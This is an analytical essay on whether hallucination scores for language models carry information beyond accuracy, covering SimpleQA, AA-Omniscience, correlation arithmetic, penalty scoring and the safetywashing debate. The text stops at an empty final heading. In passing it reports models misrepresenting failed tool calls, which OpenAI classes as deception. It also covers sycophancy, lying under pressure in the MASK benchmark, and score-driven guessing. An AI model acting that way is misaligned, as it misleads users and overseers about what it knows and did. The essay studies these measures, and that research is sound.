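# When a hallucination metric correlates with accuracy: whether it adds information, and how to test that it measures something distinct

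## What accuracy and hallucination scores count, and what "adding information" means

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt; ChatGPT runs on one. Developers and outside researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For factual questions, the usual score is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Many evaluations now also report a hallucination score. In the broadest usage, hallucination means output that is plausible but false or unsupported. The two scores are often correlated across models, and when they are, it isn't obvious what the hallucination score adds to accuracy.

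OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that came with the GPT-5 models in August 2025, has a table of this kind. OpenAI ran seven of its models, without web access, on a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA. Here are five of them, leaving out two small models that come back in below:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% |
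| o3 | 54% | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% |

The hallucination rate rises every time accuracy falls. The correlation is −0.98, where −1 would mean that the five points lie exactly on a falling straight line. Someone who had seen only the accuracy scores could guess each hallucination rate to within about four percentage points, and may fairly ask what the hallucination rate adds. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the rate as "checking how often the model hallucinated", which leaves open what goes into the count.

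### Correct, wrong and abstained

The counts come from a grading scheme that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced with SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, each with one short answer that two human trainers agreed on independently. To make the set hard, the trainers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong.

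A second language model compares each reply with the reference answer and gives one of three grades. A reply is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and contradicts none of it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged. It is "not attempted" if the full answer is missing but nothing in the reply conflicts with it. One example question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, while "I don't know" is graded as not attempted. Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the grader on two.

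Dividing the counts by the number of questions gives three shares: accuracy (c), error share (w) and abstention rate (a). Every reply gets exactly one grade, so

c + w + a = 1.

Some benchmarks have a fourth grade for partial answers, so the shares of answers in the four grades add up to 1. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses this grade for replies that are accurate but not detailed enough.

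### Three rates from the same counts

At least three different rates built from these shares are in use as measures of hallucination.

- **Error share** is w itself: the chance that a question drawn at random gets a wrong answer. This is what OpenAI's column shows.
- **Conditional hallucination rate** is h = w / (1 − c). It takes only the questions the model did not get right and gives the share of them on which it produced a wrong answer.
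- **Wrong given attempted** is w / (c + w). It takes only the questions the model tried to answer, so it is the risk facing a user who already has an answer on the screen.

Instead of the last of these, benchmarks often publish its complement, the share of attempted questions answered correctly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) both do this.

One pair of models shows how far the rates can part. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), o4-mini has 24% correct, 75% wrong and 1% abstained on SimpleQA. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini has 22% correct, 26% wrong and 52% abstained. (The same comparison opens the argument of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a peer-reviewed article that calls the second model GPT-5-mini.)

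For o4-mini, the conditional rate is 75 / 76, or about 99%, and wrong given attempted is 75 / 99, or about 76%. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, they are 26 / 78, or about 33%, and 26 / 48, or about 54%. So o4-mini's error share and conditional rate are roughly three times as high, but its wrong given attempted is only 1.4 times as high. The newer model declines questions much more often, but when it does answer, it is still wrong more often than right.

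The same arithmetic works for all seven models in the system card. OpenAI published the accuracy and error share columns, and the other columns can be calculated from those two, to within about a point because of rounding.

| Model | c | w | a | h = w / (1 − c) | w / (c + w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% | 42% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% | 51% |
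| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% | 74% |
| *Pearson's r with c* | | *+0.15* | *−0.78* | *+0.74* | *−0.86* |

GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking-mini are equally likely to be wrong when they answer, at 54%. Their conditional rates are 93% and 33%.

### What a correlation across models is

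The bottom row gives Pearson's r, which measures how closely two columns of numbers follow a straight line. The calculation takes each model's distance above or below the average on each score and multiplies the two distances. If models that are high on one score tend to be high on the other, the products are mostly positive. Adding the products and scaling for the spread of each column gives a number between −1 and +1. The sign shows only the direction of the relationship, so a correlation of −0.98 is as strong as one of +0.98. Here, a negative correlation means that more accurate models tend to hallucinate less.

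Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank (highest, second highest and so on) and then does the same calculation. The result depends only on how the two scores order the models, not on the size of the gaps between them. In the table of five models, the two orders are the reverse of each other, so Spearman's correlation is −1.

In both versions, each model is one data point, no matter how many questions it answered. A correlation across models therefore differs from a correlation across one model's answers, which people study to find out whether a warning signal appears on the wrong answers.

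Adding the two small models moves Pearson's r for the error share from −0.98 to +0.15, and Spearman's from −1 to +0.25. These models answer few questions correctly, but they abstain on more than half, so their error shares are also low. The choice of rate matters as much as the choice of models. Over the same seven models and the same replies, accuracy correlates positively with the conditional rate (+0.74) but negatively with the share of attempted answers that are wrong (−0.86). A reported correlation between hallucination and accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows which rate and which models were used.

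### Other scores that carry the name

The rates so far come from short questions with one right answer, and they treat every wrong answer as a hallucination. Some papers use a narrower definition. Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, an Arabic benchmark of 827 questions, class only some errors as hallucinations and exclude wrong answers that the model gives with visible doubt. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, likewise propose keeping the word for confident errors. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) similarly criticises the field for relying on correctness, which groups confident mistakes with suitably cautious ones. Under any of these definitions, w splits into confident and cautious errors, so two models with identical c, w and a could have different hallucination scores.

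A separate family of scores checks a text against a source. The model summarizes a document, and the score counts the statements that the document does not support. A true statement can still count if the model brought it in from elsewhere. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, use a dataset of this kind, in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. These scores have no obvious c, so a claim that one of them correlates with accuracy has to mean accuracy on some other test.

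For long answers, the hallucination rate depends on the unit counted. In the system card, OpenAI also reports the percentage of factual claims that contain an error and the percentage of replies with at least one major error, on prompts like those that ChatGPT users send. gpt-5-main's rate was 26% lower than GPT-4o's when counting claims and 44% lower when counting replies. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) reports the share of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that are hallucinated and the share of answers with at least one such token. For Icelandic, the model with the lowest rate by tokens is not the one with the lowest rate by answers.

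For agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser, the hallucination to count is often an invented result. OpenAI switched off the browsing tools or made them return error codes, then measured how often the model misrepresented what had happened. o3 did so 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. OpenAI classifies this as deception, though it describes the older behaviour as hallucinating information when a tool was unreliable. On SimpleQA, the same two models differ by one point in accuracy and six points in error share.

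Detector scores estimate how unsure the model was, without checking any facts. Some use the probability the model assigned to the words it produced, some use its internal activations, and others sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 of these scores on three small open models and four datasets, and found that their link to hallucination varied widely and was often weak. A detector score can therefore fail to correlate with accuracy simply because it is bad at detecting hallucinations.

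### Four senses of "adds information"

A score is redundant if, apart from noise, it gives no information about a model that accuracy doesn't already give. People who argue over whether a hallucination score is redundant may mean any of four things.

In the least demanding sense, a hallucination score adds information if it can't be calculated from accuracy alone. Some scores don't meet even this standard. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes correct abstentions in accuracy and defines hallucination as answering when the model should have abstained. In one of its tests, the model should abstain on all 100 questions, so the hallucination percentage is 100 minus the accuracy percentage. The error share on SimpleQA easily meets the standard, since o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini are two points apart in accuracy and 49 apart in errors. But the standard is weak,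 because accuracy plus a random number would also meet it.

In a more useful sense, a hallucination score adds information if it improves predictions of an outcome that matters, such as how often lawyers find false citations in a model's drafts. To test this, researchers can predict the outcome from accuracy alone, then from accuracy and the hallucination score together, and see whether the second prediction is better for models that weren't used to fit it. Psychologists call such an improvement incremental validity. Agnimo and colleagues run a similar check on single answers rather than whole models. They include answer length as a baseline, to see whether an elaborate detector predicts anything that a word count doesn't. The result always depends on the outcome chosen, so a score may help predict false citations but not coding performance.

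A hallucination score can also add information by changing which model a buyer should choose. Suppose the buyer uses the penalty score that Wei and colleagues suggest, which counts a correct answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −λ. A model then scores c − λw, where c and w are its shares of correct and wrong answers. On accuracy alone (λ = 0), o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24% to 22%. The two tie at λ ≈ 0.04, so gpt-5-thinking-mini is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 4% of the credit for a correct one.

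*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) applies the same formula to the eight models in the original SimpleQA results. GPT-4o is second on accuracy and sixth when λ = 1. At λ = 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku take the top two places, although they decline three quarters of the questions and have the lowest accuracy of the eight, at under 6%. A program that always abstained would score zero and beat all eight. The second column can therefore change a decision, but whether the change is an improvement depends on choosing the right λ, which varies with the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up figure for the capacity of a lift.

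In the most demanding sense, a hallucination score adds information if it measures a different property of the model than accuracy does. The property usually proposed is the model's awareness of what it knows and what it doesn't. Yona and colleagues distinguish this awareness from encoding more facts, and argue that most progress on factual questions has come from encoding more facts. Accuracy mainly measures how many facts a model has, so a hallucination score that measured awareness would be measuring a different property.

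Evidence for such a claim usually includes both convergent validity, which means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same property, and discriminant validity, which means that it agrees less with measures of different properties. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) apply both ideas to AI benchmarks using Spearman correlations between model rankings. They also note that hardly any benchmark has been validated, so a new score has no trusted standard to be compared with.

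A score can add information in one of these senses but not in another. Two exams in the same subject measure one property, yet their average usually predicts a student's later results better than either exam does, because the errors partly cancel. A hallucination score could improve a prediction in the same way, as a second noisy measure of how much the model knows. Random noise in a score can also change a buyer's choice without giving the buyer any information. And a sound measure of a model's awareness of its limits might not help predict an outcome that doesn't depend on that awareness, such as success on coding tasks where the tests catch every mistake.

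## The case that a strong correlation makes the score redundant

Suppose a company replaces o4-mini with o3. On the SimpleQA figures above, the error share falls from 75% to 46%, so the company could truthfully announce that hallucinations are down by almost two fifths. But accuracy also rises by 30 points, and both models answer almost every question. o3 knows more of the answers, but these figures are no evidence that it is better at recognising when it doesn't know.

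Announcements like this are the main reason for treating a correlated hallucination score as redundant. Developers raise accuracy anyway, largely by training bigger models on more data. If the hallucination score improves whenever accuracy does, they can report the same gain as progress in both capability and safety. *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), is named after this practice. They point out that it doesn't require bad faith, since people tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research.

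The argument also affects what researchers should work on. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post about the same study, argues that a problem that shrinks whenever models become more capable will shrink without researchers' help, so they should work on problems that persist. The post applies this only to benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise, not to "diagnostic" ones, which check whether a model has reached some threshold.

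### Two names for one thing

Psychologists have long had similar trouble with questionnaires. They call it the "jangle fallacy" to assume that two scales measure different things because they have different names. Grit and conscientiousness are a familiar example. People report whether they are hard workers on one grit questionnaire, and whether they work hard on one conscientiousness questionnaire.

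In *The problem of empirical redundancy of constructs in organizational research*, Le, Schmidt and colleagues (2010) complain of "old wine in new wineskins" in workplace research. They appeal to parsimony, the principle that a science should explain what it observes with as few concepts as possible. If any finding about one concept could equally be a finding about another, keeping both makes it harder for results to build on each other.

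Le and colleagues think researchers can far too easily argue that two concepts differ in theory, so they require the concepts to differ in the data as well. The correlation between the two must be clearly below 1 after correcting for measurement error, and they should relate differently to other variables.

Le and colleagues surveyed 292 employees twice about job satisfaction and commitment to their employer. The corrected correlation between the two was 0.91, although few people doubt that they are different ideas. Both were also related in much the same way to people's general tendency towards good or bad moods. Le and colleagues concluded that the two may be indistinguishable in practice.

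Accuracy and hallucination are also easy to separate in theory, since a model could know very little and always admit it. Someone who accepts the argument from parsimony will still want evidence that real models differ in this way before giving hallucination its own score.

### How Ren and colleagues measured the overlap

Ren and colleagues devised a calculation that can be applied to any safety benchmark. They started with a table of scores that has a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), MedQA (medical exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

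They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Without this step, a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more than one on which the models score close together. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If z_ij is the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j, then

capability score of model i = v_1 z_i1 + v_2 z_i2 + … + v_12 z_i12,

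where the weights v are the ones, with squares adding up to 1, that spread the models out the most. This sum is the first principal component. It accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the table for chat models, and for 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to hold a conversation. The chat models' scores ran from −7.56, for a Qwen 1.5 model with half a billion parameters, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The weighting probably matters little: in a reply under the forum post, adamk expected a plain average of the benchmarks to give very similar results.

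The last step was to score each safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, then calculate Spearman's correlation between that score and the capability score, expressed as a percentage (81.2% means 0.812). Each safety score was also correlated with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, for the 21 chat models with an available estimate. Compute is a useful check because it doesn't depend on any benchmark.

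The capability score comes from different questions than the safety score. So a high correlation can't arise just because two scores share the same counts, as c and w do on SimpleQA. (The authors' results on calibration are an exception, because there they compared accuracy with the Brier score on the same questions.)

### Results for truthfulness and hallucination

The best-known result concerns TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Chat models' scores on MC1, a multiple-choice version, had a correlation of 81.2% with capability and 83.1% with training compute.

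Ren and colleagues offer some comparisons for judging whether that correlation is high. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to test much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers call anything below 40% low. By these standards, TruthfulQA looks like one more capability benchmark, and they write that for chat models it "seems to be a rebrand for accuracy". It correlates with the capability score more strongly than do four of the twelve benchmarks used to compute that score, including the mathematics benchmark MATH, whose correlation with the score is 61.5%.

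An appendix to the paper has results for other truthfulness and hallucination scores. Here they are with the result for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user prefers.

| Score | Correlation with capability, chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (MC1) | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers: truthful | 32.8% | 74.7% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers: truthful × informative | 72.9% | 49.6% |
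| HaluEval, all tasks | 56.7% | 71.6% |
| HaluEval, question answering | 18.4% | 46.5% |
| HaluEval, summarization | 34.2% | 53.5% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 89.2% | 69.2% |
| Sycophancy (higher = less sycophantic) | −66.8% | −65.6% |

The 81.2% correlation is less relevant to hallucination rates than it first appears, because MC1 is itself an accuracy score. Each answer is marked right or wrong, with no separate grade for declining, so the error share is always 1 minus accuracy. The correlation shows that models that are more accurate on questions about misconceptions also tend to be more accurate on other questions. It can't show whether models that know more are also better at declining to answer when they don't know.

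In the written version, a reply such as "I have no comment" can count as truthful because it contains nothing false, but it isn't informative. For chat models, the truthful score has a correlation of only 32.8% with capability. Multiplying it by the informative score, which penalises models for evading the question, raises the correlation to 72.9%. This fits the SimpleQA figures, where the models that abstained most broke the link between accuracy and error share. But the pattern is reversed for base models, so it doesn't hold for the two formulas in general.

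HaluEval tests whether a model can recognize hallucinations in answers it is given. A model that does this well may still hallucinate often in its own answers.

Three of the seven truthfulness and hallucination scores in the table fall below the paper's 40% threshold for chat models. Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that measures of hallucination are "generally prone to safetywashing". That conclusion seems fair for MC1 and HaluEval's dialogue task, but I would put less weight on it for the truthful score, which is the closest of the seven to an error rate.

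Sycophancy scores correlate negatively with capability, because more capable chat models agreed with the user more often and so scored worse. The authors argue that this protects the benchmark from safetywashing, since nobody can improve the score just by training a bigger model. But capability scores still predict sycophancy about as well as one capability benchmark predicts another. The sign of the correlation matters to the worry about misleading announcements, but the argument from parsimony depends only on the correlation's size, so it applies to the sycophancy score nearly as much as to TruthfulQA.

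### What has changed since 2024

These findings come from open models available by mid-2024, such as Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon. Even then, GPT-4o scored clearly above all of them when Ren and colleagues added it to a reduced version of the calculation.

Later work supports the general pattern, with exceptions. Desai and colleagues found that several kinds of safety benchmark agree more with capability benchmarks than with one another, though refusal benchmarks don't. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the correlation with capability can depend heavily on the choice of metric. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks they used, models read records of AI agents at work and identify the unsafe ones. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records) had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. Specificity, the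 success rate on safe records alone, is computed from the same answers but had a correlation of only 0.16. On the first nine models tested, the correlation for specificity had been 0.85.

The correlation for a single benchmark can also change over time. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, but even larger models later did better. According to the forum post, sycophancy might follow the same pattern.

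### How far the argument reaches

The cut-offs don't come from a calculation. Among 26 models, guessing each model's rank on TruthfulQA from its capability rank is typically off by about four places. At a correlation of 40% the typical error is about seven places, and with no information it is seven and a half. So it is reasonable to call 40% low, but whether an error of four places is small enough to ignore depends on what the ranking is for. Applied strictly, the cut-offs would also make most capability benchmarks redundant with each other, yet developers still report results on mathematics and medical questions separately.

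Le and colleagues set a stricter standard for redundancy, requiring both a correlation near 1 and similar relationships with other variables. But two scales with a moderate raw correlation can still meet it, because measurement error lowers correlations, and a raw correlation of 0.60 may hide a true one close to 1. So neither a moderate nor a high raw correlation with accuracy is enough to establish whether a hallucination score is redundant.

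Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation isn't a reason to favor a score either. Random numbers would also correlate weakly with accuracy. Wang and colleagues add that failing to find a relationship doesn't prove that a score measures a distinct property, because with about 20 models they could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.62.

The most serious limit is that a correlation across models describes the models people happen to have built. The user shash42 raised this in a comment on the forum post. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. Picking more models with special safety training could also lower the correlation. The user adamk replied that the correlations aren't causal and do depend on the set of models, but defended them as a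 practical starting point.

For the same reason, a correlation across 26 other models doesn't show whether error share and accuracy will move together between two versions of one model. If a team retrains a model to decline when it is unsure, and its error share falls while its accuracy stays the same, the team has learned something it could not have learned from the accuracy score.

### Who has to prove what

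People who think the score is redundant can accept these limits and still argue that whoever proposes a new score should show that it measures something new, because each one takes up attention and gives developers another number to advertise. Ren and colleagues therefore ask the makers of every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability.

People who consider the score redundant have some evidence that arguments alone can't show that a metric measures something distinct. Scores on ANLI, a set of deliberately tricky language questions, had an 81.5% correlation with capability, while resistance to human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) had a correlation of −31.4%. Yet researchers can give similar reasons for thinking that any test of robustness against hostile inputs measures something other than capability.

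Those who consider the score redundant also doubt that people would keep to a rule of using it only to compare versions of one model. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes unambiguous questions as a comprehension test to accompany the ambiguous ones. Scores on the unambiguous questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result for its Gemma models. In image recognition research, early work on corrupted images used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work drifted away from them. These cases are a good reason to distrust a score published without its accuracy figure, but a weaker reason to drop an error share reported next to accuracy in the same table, where readers can check whether both moved together.

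A score can be shown to measure something other than accuracy, at least for a property related to hallucination. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate honesty from accuracy by asking each model about a fact in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, and then asking again in neutral terms. Accuracy compares the neutral answer with the truth, and honesty compares the answer under pressure with the neutral one. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because a model with no consistent neutral answer can't be counted as lying, and weaker models may have fewer consistent answers. The honesty score also excludes hallucination by definition, because a model that gives the same false answer both times is counted as inaccurate but honest.

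## The case that a correlated score can still be worth reporting

People who want to keep a correlated hallucination score can accept all the correlations above. They argue that a correlation describes a whole set of models, while a user usually chooses between two of them and a developer modifies one. Even a strong correlation can be a poor guide to either decision.

### How often a strong correlation is wrong about a pair

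Suppose a hallucination score, reversed so that higher is better, correlates with accuracy at r = 0.9. The two scores share r², or 81%, of their variance, which leaves 19% unshared. Variance is in squared units, so guessing hallucination scores from accuracy still produces errors about √0.19, or 44%, as large as guessing them with no knowledge of the models.

For a choice between two models, it is more useful to know how often the two scores disagree about which is better. Pick two models at random and take the difference between them on each score. If the scores are jointly normal (roughly, bell-shaped and related by a straight line), the two differences have opposite signs with probability

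arccos(r) / π,

where arccos(r) is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is r. At r = 1 the angle is zero and the scores never disagree. At r = 0 it is a right angle and they disagree half the time.

| r | Unshared variance | Pairs the two scores order differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 36% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 19% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.98 | 4% | 6% |

When the two scores correlate at r = 0.9, the more accurate model has the worse hallucination score in about one pair out of seven. These reversals are more common among models of similar accuracy, which are the ones users tend to shortlist. At this correlation, reversals occur in 23% of pairs that are half a standard deviation apart in accuracy, but in only about 0.2% of pairs two standard deviations apart. Noise in either score also produces reversals, so not all of them reflect real differences between models.

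### What a wrong answer has to cost

A disagreement matters only if it could change somebody's choice. Take the penalty score from the first section, c − λw, where a wrong answer costs λ times what a right answer is worth. If model A is more accurate than model B, the two tie when

λ = (c_A − c_B) / (w_A − w_B).

Above that value, B is the better choice. But if A also has the lower error share, the ratio is negative, and A is better whatever the penalty.

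For o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, the ratio is 0.04, as mentioned earlier. The older model attempts an extra 51% of the questions, but its share of right answers is only 2 points higher, while its share of wrong answers is 49 points higher.

For the five OpenAI models whose accuracy and error share correlate at −0.98, the more accurate of any two models always has the lower error share. The penalty score therefore ranks the five in the same order as accuracy alone at every λ.

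The error share does help in deciding whether to use any of the models. Leaving every question unanswered scores zero, and gpt-5-thinking beats that only while λ is below 55 / 40, or about 1.4. For GPT-4o the limit is 44 / 52, or about 0.85. Accuracy and the correlation alone don't determine these limits, because the correlation would still be −0.98 if all five error shares were a tenth of their size.

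### Why accuracy on its own rewards guessing

A developer who changes a model has another reason to look at errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring models on accuracy alone encourages developers to build models that guess.

Suppose a model has a probability p of being right about a question. Its expected accuracy score is p if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. OpenAI gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and "I don't know" has none.

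With a penalty for errors, the expected score for answering becomes p − λ(1 − p), which is positive only if

p > λ / (1 + λ).

Guessing is worthwhile above 50% confidence when the penalty λ for a wrong answer is 1, above 75% when it is 3, and above 90% when it is 9. Accuracy is the case where λ = 0, so the confidence threshold is zero.

This matters because most influential benchmarks rely mainly on accuracy. In its original paper, OpenAI looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though its grading instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

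Kalai and colleagues also tested whether accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a fix for hallucination. They ran four models on SimpleQA, first normally and then with a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they don't match. The article gives accuracy and the penalty score at λ = 1, and subtracting the penalty score from accuracy gives the error share.

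| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Error share, before → after | λ above which the check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.3 |

The last column is approximate because it comes from rounded figures. Even so, the check is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

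These results also show why a correlation across models is a poor guide to the effects of changing one model. Among OpenAI's five models, lower error shares go with higher accuracy, but the check lowered both error share and accuracy in each of these four models. A developer who used the correlation to predict the check's effect on accuracy would have expected it to rise.

Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that the field needs more hallucination scores. They think a few separate tests will have little influence while the main benchmarks reward guessing, so they want those benchmarks to state a penalty for errors in the question itself. When they did this on SimpleQA, with penalties from 0 to 9, the check improved the score of every model. (At zero penalty, they used it to pick the better of two answers, not to abstain.)

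An error share published beside accuracy is a weaker remedy, since developers can ignore it. But unlike a single penalized score, it lets readers apply their own penalty λ. At λ = 1, a model that gets half the questions right and half wrong scores zero, the same as a model that never answers, though few users would regard the two as interchangeable.

### A test that asks models to abstain

The best evidence that accuracy and hallucination can diverge across many models comes from the AA-Omniscience benchmark. Jackson and colleagues built it at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks language models. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised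 or discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy.

Models answer without web access or other tools. The instructions tell them to say when they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place and the answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct.

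The benchmark's hallucination rate is the conditional rate, h. A partially correct answer lowers accuracy but doesn't count as a hallucination. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the penalty score with λ = 1, or c − w, on a scale from −100 to 100.

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models for the launch in November 2025, and only three scored above zero. Here are four of the 36, with error shares calculated from the published figures:

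| Model | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Error share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about ten more questions per hundred. Any user who minds wrong answers would prefer Grok 4, but accuracy alone gives no reason to choose it.

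Across these four models, accuracy correlates at +0.87 with the conditional rate and at +0.83 with the error share, so the more accurate models hallucinated more on both measures. But these four were chosen as examples and can't represent all 36. Jackson and colleagues report a looser pattern overall. Among models with published sizes, larger ones were clearly more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Some models that scored high on general ability, such as MiniMax M2, did badly on the index because they guessed so often. By contrast, Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores rose with both capability and training compute.

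A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model the right choice. Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest rate of the 36 models, but it overtakes Claude 4.1 Opus on the penalty score only when λ is above about 2. At that penalty both score below zero, so a user would do better to leave these questions unanswered. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a model refusing every question would have come fourth on their index, though the most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions. The questions are hard by design, so every model might score above zero on everyday questions at the same penalty.

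### The standings in October 2026

Scores have risen a lot since the launch, but the most accurate model is still not the one that hallucinates least. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that drops questions that had become too easy, has a different leader for each of its three scores. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest conditional hallucination rate (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, the new name for the index (54).

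The missing figures for two of these models can be calculated from their published scores. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so its error share must be about 68 − 46 = 22%. Its conditional rate is therefore about 69%, meaning that it gives a wrong answer to about two in three of the questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and conditional rate of 11% imply an accuracy of about 59% and an error share of about 5%.

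The choice between these two switches at λ ≈ 0.5. Sensible users could fall on either side of that threshold, unlike the 0.04 threshold for the two older OpenAI models. Someone collecting ideas to check later might reasonably prefer the extra nine points of accuracy, but someone who will act on the answers unchecked should probably prefer Carbon.

Gemini 4 Argon's conditional hallucination rate is 4%, but its accuracy is no more than about 48%. That limit follows from the 4% rate and its net score, which can't be above 46 because the model isn't among the top three on that measure.

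### What happens when developers train on a score

Developers also read these tables and try to improve the numbers in them. Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. The correlation between accuracy and hallucination is one such regularity, so it may hold across models trained without regard to the hallucination score and then fail once developers train models to improve that score.

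The correlation can also fail when developers optimize only for accuracy. If a model learns a fact it used to get wrong, accuracy rises and the error share falls by the same amount. But if it starts guessing on questions it used to decline, both can rise. Ten guesses that each have a 10% chance of being right produce, on average, one right answer and nine wrong ones. Accuracy is a good proxy for having few errors as long as most gains come from learning facts, but it gets worse as developers find it easier to gain points by guessing.

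Kalai and colleagues point out that benchmark scores influence the choice of data, architecture and algorithms throughout development, so a scoring rule can shape a model without anyone intending it or training directly on the benchmark. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar failure in training from human ratings. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so confidence and fluency correlate with reward, and training on that reward can increase both without making the answers more accurate.

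A hallucination score can be abused in the same way. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in August 2026, at 1%. A developer can achieve a rate that low by making a model decline nearly every question, so the score should be reported alongside accuracy.

Developers now have a commercial reason to work on both. By June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) was including both scores in its general ranking of models, with a weight of 8% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 4% for avoiding hallucination. With those weights, answering one more question that the model would otherwise have declined improves its ranking score only if

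p > 1 / (3 − 2c − h).

For a model with 50% accuracy and a 50% conditional rate, the threshold is two thirds, whereas with accuracy alone it would be zero. If developers respond, newer models will abstain more than older models with similar knowledge, and a correlation calculated on the older models will be out of date.

### Whether this rescues a strongly correlated score

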